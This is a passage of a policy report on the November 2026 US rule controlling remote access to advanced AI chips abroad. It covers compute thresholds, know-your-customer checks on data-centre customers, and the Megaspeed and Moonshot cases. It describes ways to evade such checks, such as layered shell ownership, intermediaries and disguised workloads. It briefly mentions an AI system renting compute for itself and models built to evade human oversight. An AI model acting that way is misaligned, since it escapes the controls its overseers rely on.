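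Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. The Commerce Department could require a licence if it found the rental posed a risk to national security. The uses that the bill lists as possible risks include training models for automated cyberattacks or for systems that evade human oversight. The bill covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

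The Senate had not voted on the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November 2026, more than ten months after the House passed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

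BIS released the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November, before the Senate had acted. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, though he soon returned. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS has considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

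### How a sale works under the new rule

The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a licence to send restricted chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP to or for covered companies. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A ByteDance subsidiary in London would therefore count. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

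Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer has an order for 50 servers from a data centre in Sydney. The sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer asks the data centre for the results of its KYC checks. These must show whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers.
2. The manufacturer works out how much TPP covered companies can use, or will be able to use, at the site and any sites linked to it.
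3. If the total exceeds 12 million, the manufacturer applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
4. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the manufacturer must resolve the doubt before it ships. Otherwise BIS will presume that it knew of a forbidden use.
5. If the total is below the threshold, the manufacturer can ship without a licence under this section. It must warn the data centre that a later change to the restricted use would need BIS's permission.
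6. If the data centre later takes on enough Chinese business to pass the threshold, the company making that change must apply for a licence, even though the servers stay where they are.

The manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building the servers in Taiwan. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't apply if the manufacturer has reason to know of the restricted use.

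In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by failing to ask. The new rule goes further by making silence count against the seller. The seller therefore has a reason to demand the files, and the data centre has a reason to provide them if it wants more chips. BIS can punish the seller through the seller's American business or supply of American technology without having an officer in Sydney.

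However, the files may never reach BIS. Suppliers must obtain and keep the records, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and the rule requires that suppliers be able to provide them. The records are useful for an investigation, but they don't give BIS a running register of who rents what. BIS could still miss a false answer that a supplier had accepted in good faith.

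### Indirect customers and linked sites

The rule's preamble, which explains how BIS reads the text, gives "for" a broad meaning because a Chinese company could try to rent through an intermediary. Holland & Knight describes a data centre customer that is based outside the covered countries but trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies models to one. If the exporter has reason to know this, the customer's compute can count towards the threshold. The preamble also mentions corporate restructurings and spin-offs, so the KYC checks must cover who controls a customer as well as where it is headquartered.

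Whom a customer trains models for is much harder to check than a contract. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s on a bare-metal lease may train a model for a client in Beijing, and the data centre will see only a Singapore company and its electricity use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement extends to training or supplying models for covered companies. In practice, the data centre would have to ask the start-up about its clients and decide whether to believe the answer.

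The rule counts separate data centres as one if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them so that they work "as a unified whole", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The link can be digital, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them. An operator that rented a Chinese company 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Sydney as one pooled service would exceed the threshold, although neither site would exceed it alone. Two unrelated providers that each rented the company 400 would not necessarily exceed it, because their sites might not be linked.

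### The threshold in chips

The TPP of an H100 is 15,832, which comes from its peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore give covered companies access to up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. BIS did not publish a conversion of the threshold into amounts of hardware. The estimates below come from National Law Review.

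| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B200's figure of 36,000 TPP is less than half the 80,000 implied by Datasection's advertised speed. Manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, and the official measure excludes that gain. At 36,000 each, the 5,000 B200s in the Osaka lease still total 180 million TPP, or 15 times the threshold. A customer could cross the threshold by renting 334 B200s, which would cost about $9 million a year at Datasection's price of about $3.10 per chip per hour.

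WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of the small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, but that allowance limited how many chips a customer could buy in a year. The new threshold limits how much capacity covered companies can use at a data centre, whoever owns the chips.

The threshold depends on capacity, regardless of how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for a year would stay below it, even though the second could do far more computing. But capacity is much easier to check than usage, because even on a bare-metal lease the operator knows how many machines it has assigned to a customer.

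Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether capacity rented by different customers is added together when applying the 12 million TPP threshold. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale refer to access for covered "companies", which suggests a total for the whole data centre, while Katten refers to access for "a" company, which suggests a separate total for each. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s at one site, they would exceed the threshold together, but none would come near it alone. An operator with many small Chinese customers would want an answer from BIS before deciding whether to apply for a licence.

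### The older test of half a site

In the rule's preamble, BIS also reinterprets the 2023 control. It now says that a chip was "for" a covered company if that company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, which it defines as using more than 50 percent of the total compute. The two tests cover different rentals. A Chinese company that rented all 600 H100s at a small site would have only 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but it would be the exclusive user under the older control. If it rented 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s at a larger site, it would use just 20 percent of the compute but exceed the new threshold by about a third.

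Limiting a customer to a share of a site's chips works poorly for very large data centres. In a cluster of 36,000 chips, the size that Aolani Cloud planned in Malaysia, a Chinese company could use more than 17,000 chips and still have less than half. An operator can also lower a customer's share by adding machines for other customers. Nvidia's reported 51 percent quota has the same problems, which the fixed threshold in § 744.24 avoids.

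### Chips already installed

Most export rules depend on what the exporter knows at shipment. The new rule also covers chips that are already in a foreign data centre. BIS says a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one is a "transfer (in-country)" and needs authorisation. WilmerHale adds that the duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The control also applies to American companies' foreign data centres.

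Operators that were already providing covered companies with more computing power than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule applies this deadline to "significant" computing power without defining the word, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who miss the deadline could face restrictions on future exports. Such restrictions would matter more to an operator planning to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

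Under one exception to the data centre control, a data centre needs no licence for compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content using information such as users' past behaviour. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems heavily, so the exception could be valuable to a company such as ByteDance. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, and anyone relying on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

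The machines that run a recommender can usually do other AI work too. On a bare-metal lease, the operator would have trouble proving that the customer had used them "exclusively" for recommendations. Investigators could later compare the report to BIS with other evidence, but the report alone would not show what the customer had run.

### Five countries with extra controls

The rule separately requires a licence for restricted chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved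 entities, but Jones Day and National Law Review list only the five countries.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this country licence, provided the supplier reports each month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. This gives BIS regular data on the chips that American companies install in these countries. When other buyers apply for a licence, BIS can ask for information and refuse the licence if the answers are unsatisfactory.

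A cluster in Malaysia owned by AWS would therefore not need the country licence, but it would need a licence under § 744.24 if it served covered companies above the threshold. A cluster owned by Aolani, which is not American, could need a licence on both grounds.

The country controls also put pressure on host states. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding entities to the Entity List, an American export blacklist. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia chose to share those disclosures, they could help the United States check a supplier's account.

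### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but it does not explicitly mention remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new legal authority. When McCormick introduced the Senate version, he said that under existing law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign users train models on restricted chips remotely. BIS nevertheless required a license for such training eleven months later.

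BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its best argument is that the licence applies to the hardware. Export law already restricts some shipments based on how the buyer will use the goods, and BIS can say that it has only added another forbidden use. This argument works well for the Taiwanese manufacturer shipping new servers to Sydney, because there is a shipment to control.

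The argument is harder to make for servers already in Sydney. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item stays where it is, so taking on a Chinese customer might qualify. But an operator that served the same Chinese customer before and after 19 November has made no such change, and WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition makes the 90-day licence necessary. The legal basis is therefore weakest for existing leases such as the one in Osaka, and these are the leases BIS most wants to control.

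A company that objects may find it hard to get a court ruling. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the usual statutory review of agency action, although some constitutional and other claims remain possible. A neocloud that depends on American chips also has a commercial reason to avoid suing the agency that licenses them. Congress could settle most of the uncertainty by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

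### The new reading of the 2023 control

BIS describes its 50 percent test as a clarification. In the preamble, it says that the older control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments whose recipient or end user is a covered company, and it advises companies that violated the control to disclose this voluntarily. A data centre operator could therefore learn in November 2026 that servers it bought for a Chinese customer in 2025 had needed a licence.

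National Law Review criticizes this as a new restriction presented as an old one. A good deal of evidence supports its complaint. BIS had long told cloud companies that computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and its 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies concerned military and weapons uses. McCormick, a supporter of tighter controls, evidently didn't think the existing law covered rentals. The Osaka lease reportedly had an exit clause in case American rules changed, which suggests that the parties believed the existing rules allowed the lease.

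BIS can reply that the 2023 text never limited "for an entity" to purchases, and that a server bought solely to serve a Chinese company is "for" that company in the ordinary sense. If Tencent was indeed the only user of the servers in the Osaka lease, for example, they were clearly for Tencent. BIS's reading seems reasonable as a rule for future sales to such sites. Punishing companies for past sales would be much harder to justify, because BIS had given them little warning that it read the control this way.

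### Compute inside the United States

According to National Law Review, § 744.24 does not by its terms apply to compute rented from a facility in the United States. The rule is about exports, and chips in a Texan data centre have never left the country. It therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company that loses its lease in Osaka from trying to rent the same type of chip in Texas.

The omission makes it harder to stop what happens than to find out about it. The United States has territorial control over the Texan site, but there may be nothing to investigate if the rental is legal. McCormick's office defines remote access by who the user is and what kind of chip it uses, so the Remote Access Security Act might cover American sites as well.

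Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) says that the bill would let American cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would protect providers that want to cooperate, but a provider could still stay silent to keep a customer. The November rule places stricter duties on foreign data centres that want American chips than this bill would place on domestic providers.

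### Whether buyers will turn to Huawei

Nvidia has opposed export controls, arguing that they help its competitors. "If we step back, others will step in," its chief executive Jensen Huang told American lawmakers in May 2025, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*. He was talking about export controls in general, but the argument applies to this rule too. A data centre that doesn't want to open its customer files to an American supplier could buy Chinese chips. Huawei sells a system called CloudMatrix 384 that it claims can outperform Nvidia's rack of 72 B200s. If enough buyers switched, BIS would lose both the customer files and its power to refuse the next shipment.

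Nvidia is right that this kind of oversight lasts only while American chips are worth the trouble of following the rules, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. For now they seem to be. Many operators still prefer Nvidia's chips for performance and reliability, according to Tom's Hardware, and developers have built much of their software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Choosing Huawei may not free a data centre from American rules, since BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" them. The rule also lets data centres in allied countries buy American chips without this licence if they keep their business with covered companies below the threshold. A data centre with few Chinese customers would have little reason to switch to other chips, but one built for a Chinese client would have a strong reason to do so.

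### The first weeks

The clearest early responses came from suppliers. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia had been warning buyers for months that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them to legal action for serving Chinese companies. Eastland reports that Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, but those are direct sales, and the decision may be unrelated to the rental rule.

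Lawyers were advising data centres, their suppliers and their lenders to search their customer lists for companies with owners in covered countries. The law firm Katten listed this as a first task for its clients, along with finding out which existing contracts would need a licence within 90 days. Some operators may cut a Chinese customer's capacity to just under 12 million TPP, while others may apply for a licence or end the contract.

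In December 2026, it was too early to judge whether companies were complying. Existing services could continue until 17 February 2027 without a licence, and BIS could still change the rule after reading the comments. Even after the deadline, outsiders may learn little, because American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential. If providers recorded fewer Chinese customers, that would also be hard to interpret, since the customers might have left or started renting through someone else.

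## Identifying the customer behind the rental

A data centre that wants more American chips now has to tell its supplier who its customers are and who controls them. The method comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to keep criminals from using accounts under false names. A customer can defeat such a check by hiding who controls it. Even if the provider learns exactly who the customer is, the check may change nothing because no rule requires the provider to act.

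### The steps of a check

Suppose a Singapore start-up asks a data centre in Sydney for 1,000 H100s. A full check would go roughly as follows:

1. The data centre collects the start-up's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registers.
2. It traces ownership and control. It asks who owns the shares, then who owns those owners, until it reaches individual people. It also asks who can appoint the directors or make the main decisions.
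3. It asks what the start-up will use the chips for and whether it will pass any capacity on to others.
4. It screens the names against sanctions lists and export blacklists, and looks for warning signs such as money from an unclear source.
5. It keeps the answers and the supporting documents.
6. It watches for changes, such as a new owner or a request for far more capacity than the stated project needs.
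7. It reports the cases that the law defines as high risk, and refuses or ends the service if the law requires that.

Confirming a company's identity is fairly easy, since a company with a bank account will already have most of the documents. Tracing its ownership is harder because the chain of owners may run through several countries, and company registers often contain only what the company itself reported. The customer's stated purpose for renting the compute is harder still to confirm.

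### Egan and Heim's scheme

Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, turned the idea into a detailed proposal for the US government. They argue that renting out chips leaves a government with more control than selling them. Nobody can recall a chip after it reaches China, and its new owner can add it to a cluster that outsiders know nothing about. A cloud provider, by contrast, knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore oppose a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies, which they think would push those companies towards Chinese chips or other countries' providers.

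The checks would apply above a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms could make smaller training runs dangerous.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can track a customer's total compute use without looking at its code or data. They would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a provider hadn't finished the check before the customer reached the threshold, it would have to end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because a leading training run uses far more compute than most customers ever buy.

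The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 differs from this one because it counts capacity. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the American threshold but would use less than 1 percent of the compute that trained GPT-4.

Providers would have to report customers who match a government profile of high-risk customers. The profile might include owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, large data transfers to that country, or a request for much more compute than current leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a customer. Providers would also share information to catch structuring, in which a customer divides a job to stay below the threshold, although American antitrust law might limit what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim add that checking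 that a customer is a genuine legal entity could stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

Nobody has tried the scheme in this form. Its proponents acknowledge that a new regulator would know less about the technology than the providers it supervised, and might struggle to tell whether a provider was doing the checks properly.

### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to combat cyberattacks. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

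The proposal covered providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out processing, storage and networks. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, describes the proposal's requirements. Providers would have had to work out which of their users were foreign and keep those users' contact and payment details, along with the internet address, date and time of every visit to their accounts. If a provider knew that a transaction could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, it would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the customer.

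The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order remained, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements. The Cloud Security Act, the voluntary-reporting bill of June 2026, suggests that American providers still had no general duty to report misuse.

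### What banking experience suggests

For most corporate customers, American banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. From January 2024, a related rule required companies themselves to report to the US Treasury anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Egan and Heim hoped this register would make it harder to hide behind shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud provider can no longer expect to find the owners of an American shell company in the register.

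It is hard to measure how often identity checks miss a hidden owner, because successful concealment leaves no record. In 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested a related weakness by posing as consultants who wanted to set up an anonymous company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, across 182 countries. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents. The results suggest that a certificate of incorporation is weak evidence of who is behind a company, but they don't give a failure rate for banks or cloud providers, because the experiment tested only firms that sell shell companies.

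How well reporting rules work also depends on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, though customers also became more evasive. Compliance is also expensive. One estimate put financial institutions' worldwide spending on it at $274.1 billion in 2022 for financial-crime rules. A scheme for large compute rentals would involve far fewer customers and should cost much less.

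### An owner below the 25 percent line

A party can control a company while owning much less than 25 percent of it. Suppose the Singapore start-up has five shareholders with 20 percent each. Two are unrelated investment funds. The other three are holding companies, each 51 percent owned by a different intermediate company. A company in Beijing owns 51 percent of each intermediate company, and small investors hold the remaining shares at both levels.

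To find the Beijing company's share of the start-up, multiply the percentages along each path and add the three paths together:

3 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.20 ≈ 0.156, or 15.6 percent

No holding company has more than 20 percent, and each intermediate company has an indirect share of only 10.2 percent. A check that looked only for owners of 25 percent or more would therefore find nobody. But the Beijing company has a majority at every level, so it can decide how all three holding companies vote. Together they have 60 percent of the votes in the start-up:

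3 × 0.20 = 0.60

Asking who has "substantial control" of the customer ought to tell the provider who is behind the rental, but the provider would need honest answers or shareholder registers for all six companies between Beijing and Singapore.

Export controls have another test, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS wrote in September 2025. If companies that are restricted or on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, together own at least 50 percent of another company, the restrictions extend to that company too, according to a Federal Register notice. If the Beijing company were on the list, the restrictions would pass to the intermediate companies, then to the holding companies, and then to the start-up, because restricted companies would own 60 percent of it.

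The Beijing company could escape this test by reducing its stake in each intermediate company to 49 percent. It might still control them in practice if the other investors were small and rarely voted together. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, which was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension (Federal Register, 2025).

Some control doesn't involve owning shares. In the Osaka lease, one person owned 90 percent of the intermediary, NowNaw Japan, so an ownership check would have identified only that person. Tencent's reported connection to the lease was that it would use the chips, and a provider could learn this only by asking whom NowNaw was acting for.

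### Megaspeed

Several governments have investigated Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose former executive had ties to Nvidia's chief executive, but much about it remains uncertain. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. It builds data centres and rents out their computing power. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy* reports from company filings that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million.

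Trade records show that Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and equipment since changing its name, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of imports by November 2025 and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

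Megaspeed's best-documented customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes two of the largest. One was a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and the other was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both changed an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power.

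Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were similar, the deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware, so Apex may have been financing the machines it would rent from Megaspeed. The $13.3 billion includes deposits and loans, so it is not a sales total. About $300 million of it came from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

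#### Allegations and findings

American officials suspect that Megaspeed passed restricted chips to unauthorised Chinese buyers. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov relays an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation alleging that the company either gave Chinese companies access to the chips or re-exported them to China. Smuggling the chips into China would have broken American export rules, but many companies understood remote rental to be legal at the time.

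The Reuters records don't show which of these happened, if either did. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the records do not identify the end users or show that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that any hardware went to China. Business Today also carried a headline about a report of restricted Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. If investigators confirm that report, the case will involve hardware in China as well as rental.

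The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Later that month, BIS officials visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department had disclosed charges by 16 November 2026.

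A week later BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred. American suppliers now need a licence to send these companies any controlled goods, and BIS will normally refuse it.

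Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into whether servers that companies had declared as going to Malaysia had continued to another country. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, the police found insufficient evidence that Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had committed offences relating to false declarations. But they found that she had given inaccurate information to downplay her role in the company, and Singapore gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

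Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, re-exported any hardware. The prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with BIS and hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. American officials reportedly believe Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls that claim groundless, and nobody has proved it in public. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

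#### What the parties could have asked

Each party knew part of the story and could have asked for more.

| Party | What it knew or could see | A question it could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The size of Megaspeed's orders and the company's short history | Where does the money come from, and who will use the chips? |
| Server makers | The buyer, the number of machines and the delivery address | Which data centre will house them, and for which client? |
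| Megaspeed | Apex's identity, payments and contract terms | Will Apex use the capacity itself or pass it on? |
| Apex | Its owner, Alibaba, and presumably the intended users | Do the chips' export conditions allow this use? |
| BIS | Nvidia's sales records and the results of its site visit | Which customers use each cluster? |
| Singapore's police | The export declarations | Do the seller's and recipient's records match? |

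Megaspeed's finances were probably the clearest warning sign. According to Shilov, Alice Huang committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. Megaspeed had ended 2023 with $33 million in assets and no revenue. A supplier had good reason to ask who was paying, and the answer might have led to Apex. According to Reuters, Apex had prepaid roughly $4.2 billion for computing capacity, some to Megaspeed and the rest to other firms.

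Asking who made Megaspeed's decisions would have been more likely to reveal Alice Huang's role than asking who sat on its board. Her directorship ended in November 2023, but American officials described her as the chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) says she once controlled the company. The filings also named few people to question, because Swiftdata, which has owned all of Megaspeed, shares a director and a company secretary with it.

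Singapore's police received "limited cooperation" from the American server maker Supermicro and have repeatedly asked the US government for help since September 2025. They learned of American interest in Megaspeed only when BIS arrived for its site visit, more than a year after the earliest possible start of the American investigation, so the two governments had apparently worked separately for months.

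Better KYC checks might not have prevented the rentals to Apex. Alibaba's ownership of Apex was not especially hard to find, and Megaspeed could have identified its customer correctly and still gone ahead with a rental that seemed legal. Investigators would also need an inventory to tell whether someone had later removed servers from the building, since a customer file would not record that.

### Moonshot in Thailand

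Identifying the customer was apparently not the main obstacle with Moonshot AI either, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. In July 2026 the White House said Moonshot had been remotely using Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, which relays a CNBC report. Moonshot did not comment on CNBC's report. Even if the White House's claim is correct, remote use of this kind was not clearly illegal at the time.

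Later reports suggest that Moonshot kept looking for compute. CNBC's sources said it discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Bloomberg found the contracts in documents filed with regulators in Beijing. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, the 256 chips would have a combined TPP of about 13.8 million, which would exceed the November threshold if the servers are in a foreign data centre.

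Moonshot also agreed to rent B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million, but reportedly cancelled the deal after the November rule came out (The Jakarta Post, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia*, 2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, rather than the usual 15 percent. Such a large advance payment can be a warning sign, though here it may simply show how badly Moonshot wanted the chips.

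The Indonesian provider apparently knew its customer was Moonshot and still signed the contract. If the report is right about why the deal ended, the new rule mattered more than any new information about the customer. A KYC check is most useful when the law specifies what should happen once the provider has identified the customer. However, such a rule may also give the next customer a stronger reason to hide its name.

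### The privacy objection

CDT supported the aim of the January 2024 proposal but objected to how much information providers would have to collect and disclose. To identify foreign users, a provider would have to ask Americans for proof of their status too. Records of foreign users' visits could reveal when and from where they worked over a long period, even if they rented only a small virtual machine. CDT argued that this violated the principle of data minimisation, that an organisation should collect only the data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. It also thought the duties might conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

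CDT's more specific legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that also limits American investigators' requests under the CLOUD Act. It generally bars covered providers from giving the government a customer's contact and payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to include these details in their reports on AI training. CDT asked the Commerce Department to drop that requirement, limit it to companies the Act doesn't cover, or explain how it could be compatible with the Act.

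Egan and Heim's threshold would reduce much of the concern about data collection. A student who rents one chip would fall far below it, so the provider would have no reason to ask for a passport. Providers already measure every customer's usage for billing, so they could apply the threshold without collecting much new data. They would still need some personal information about large customers, such as the owners' home addresses, but that would affect far fewer people.

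The Stored Communications Act protects a large company's account details as well as an individual's, so a threshold does not solve the problem. Congress could create an exception for large training runs, or the government could obtain a subpoena in each case. Under the November 2026 rule, foreign data centres instead give customer information to chip suppliers. This probably raises fewer problems under the Act, which generally restricts providers from disclosing account details to governments but allows them to share those details with private companies. European providers would still have to comply with the GDPR. They could not simply rely on an American requirement, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for processing personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law.

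### What a correct name leaves unknown

Even if a provider identifies every owner correctly, it may not know what the customer is doing with the chips. CNBC's sources said that Moonshot wanted European chips for inference, and one said it was also interested in training. An identity check would give the same result for both uses, but an overseer might be much more concerned about a new model than about extra capacity to serve an existing one. A company with no foreign owners and a clean record could also train a dangerous model.

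The provider can ask for a statement of purpose, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that it would often be hard to verify. Training and inference can both require large amounts of compute, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the statement with what the provider already knows from the order, such as the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and the number of chip-hours. If a customer said it wanted to run a small chatbot but ordered several thousand tightly connected chips for three months, the provider would have reason to ask again.

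## What a provider can measure of a customer's work

Once the machines are running, the provider can compare the customer's use of them with what the customer said it would do. The provider's billing, power and network records can help an overseer estimate how much computing the customer did, and perhaps tell whether it was training a model or running one. Both estimates become less reliable if the customer disguises its work, and they are of little use if the provider falsifies the records.

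### The provider's four roles

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles in regulating AI. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers and how they use the machines, which investigators can consult if something goes wrong. As a verifier, it checks what customers say about themselves and their work. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws the service.

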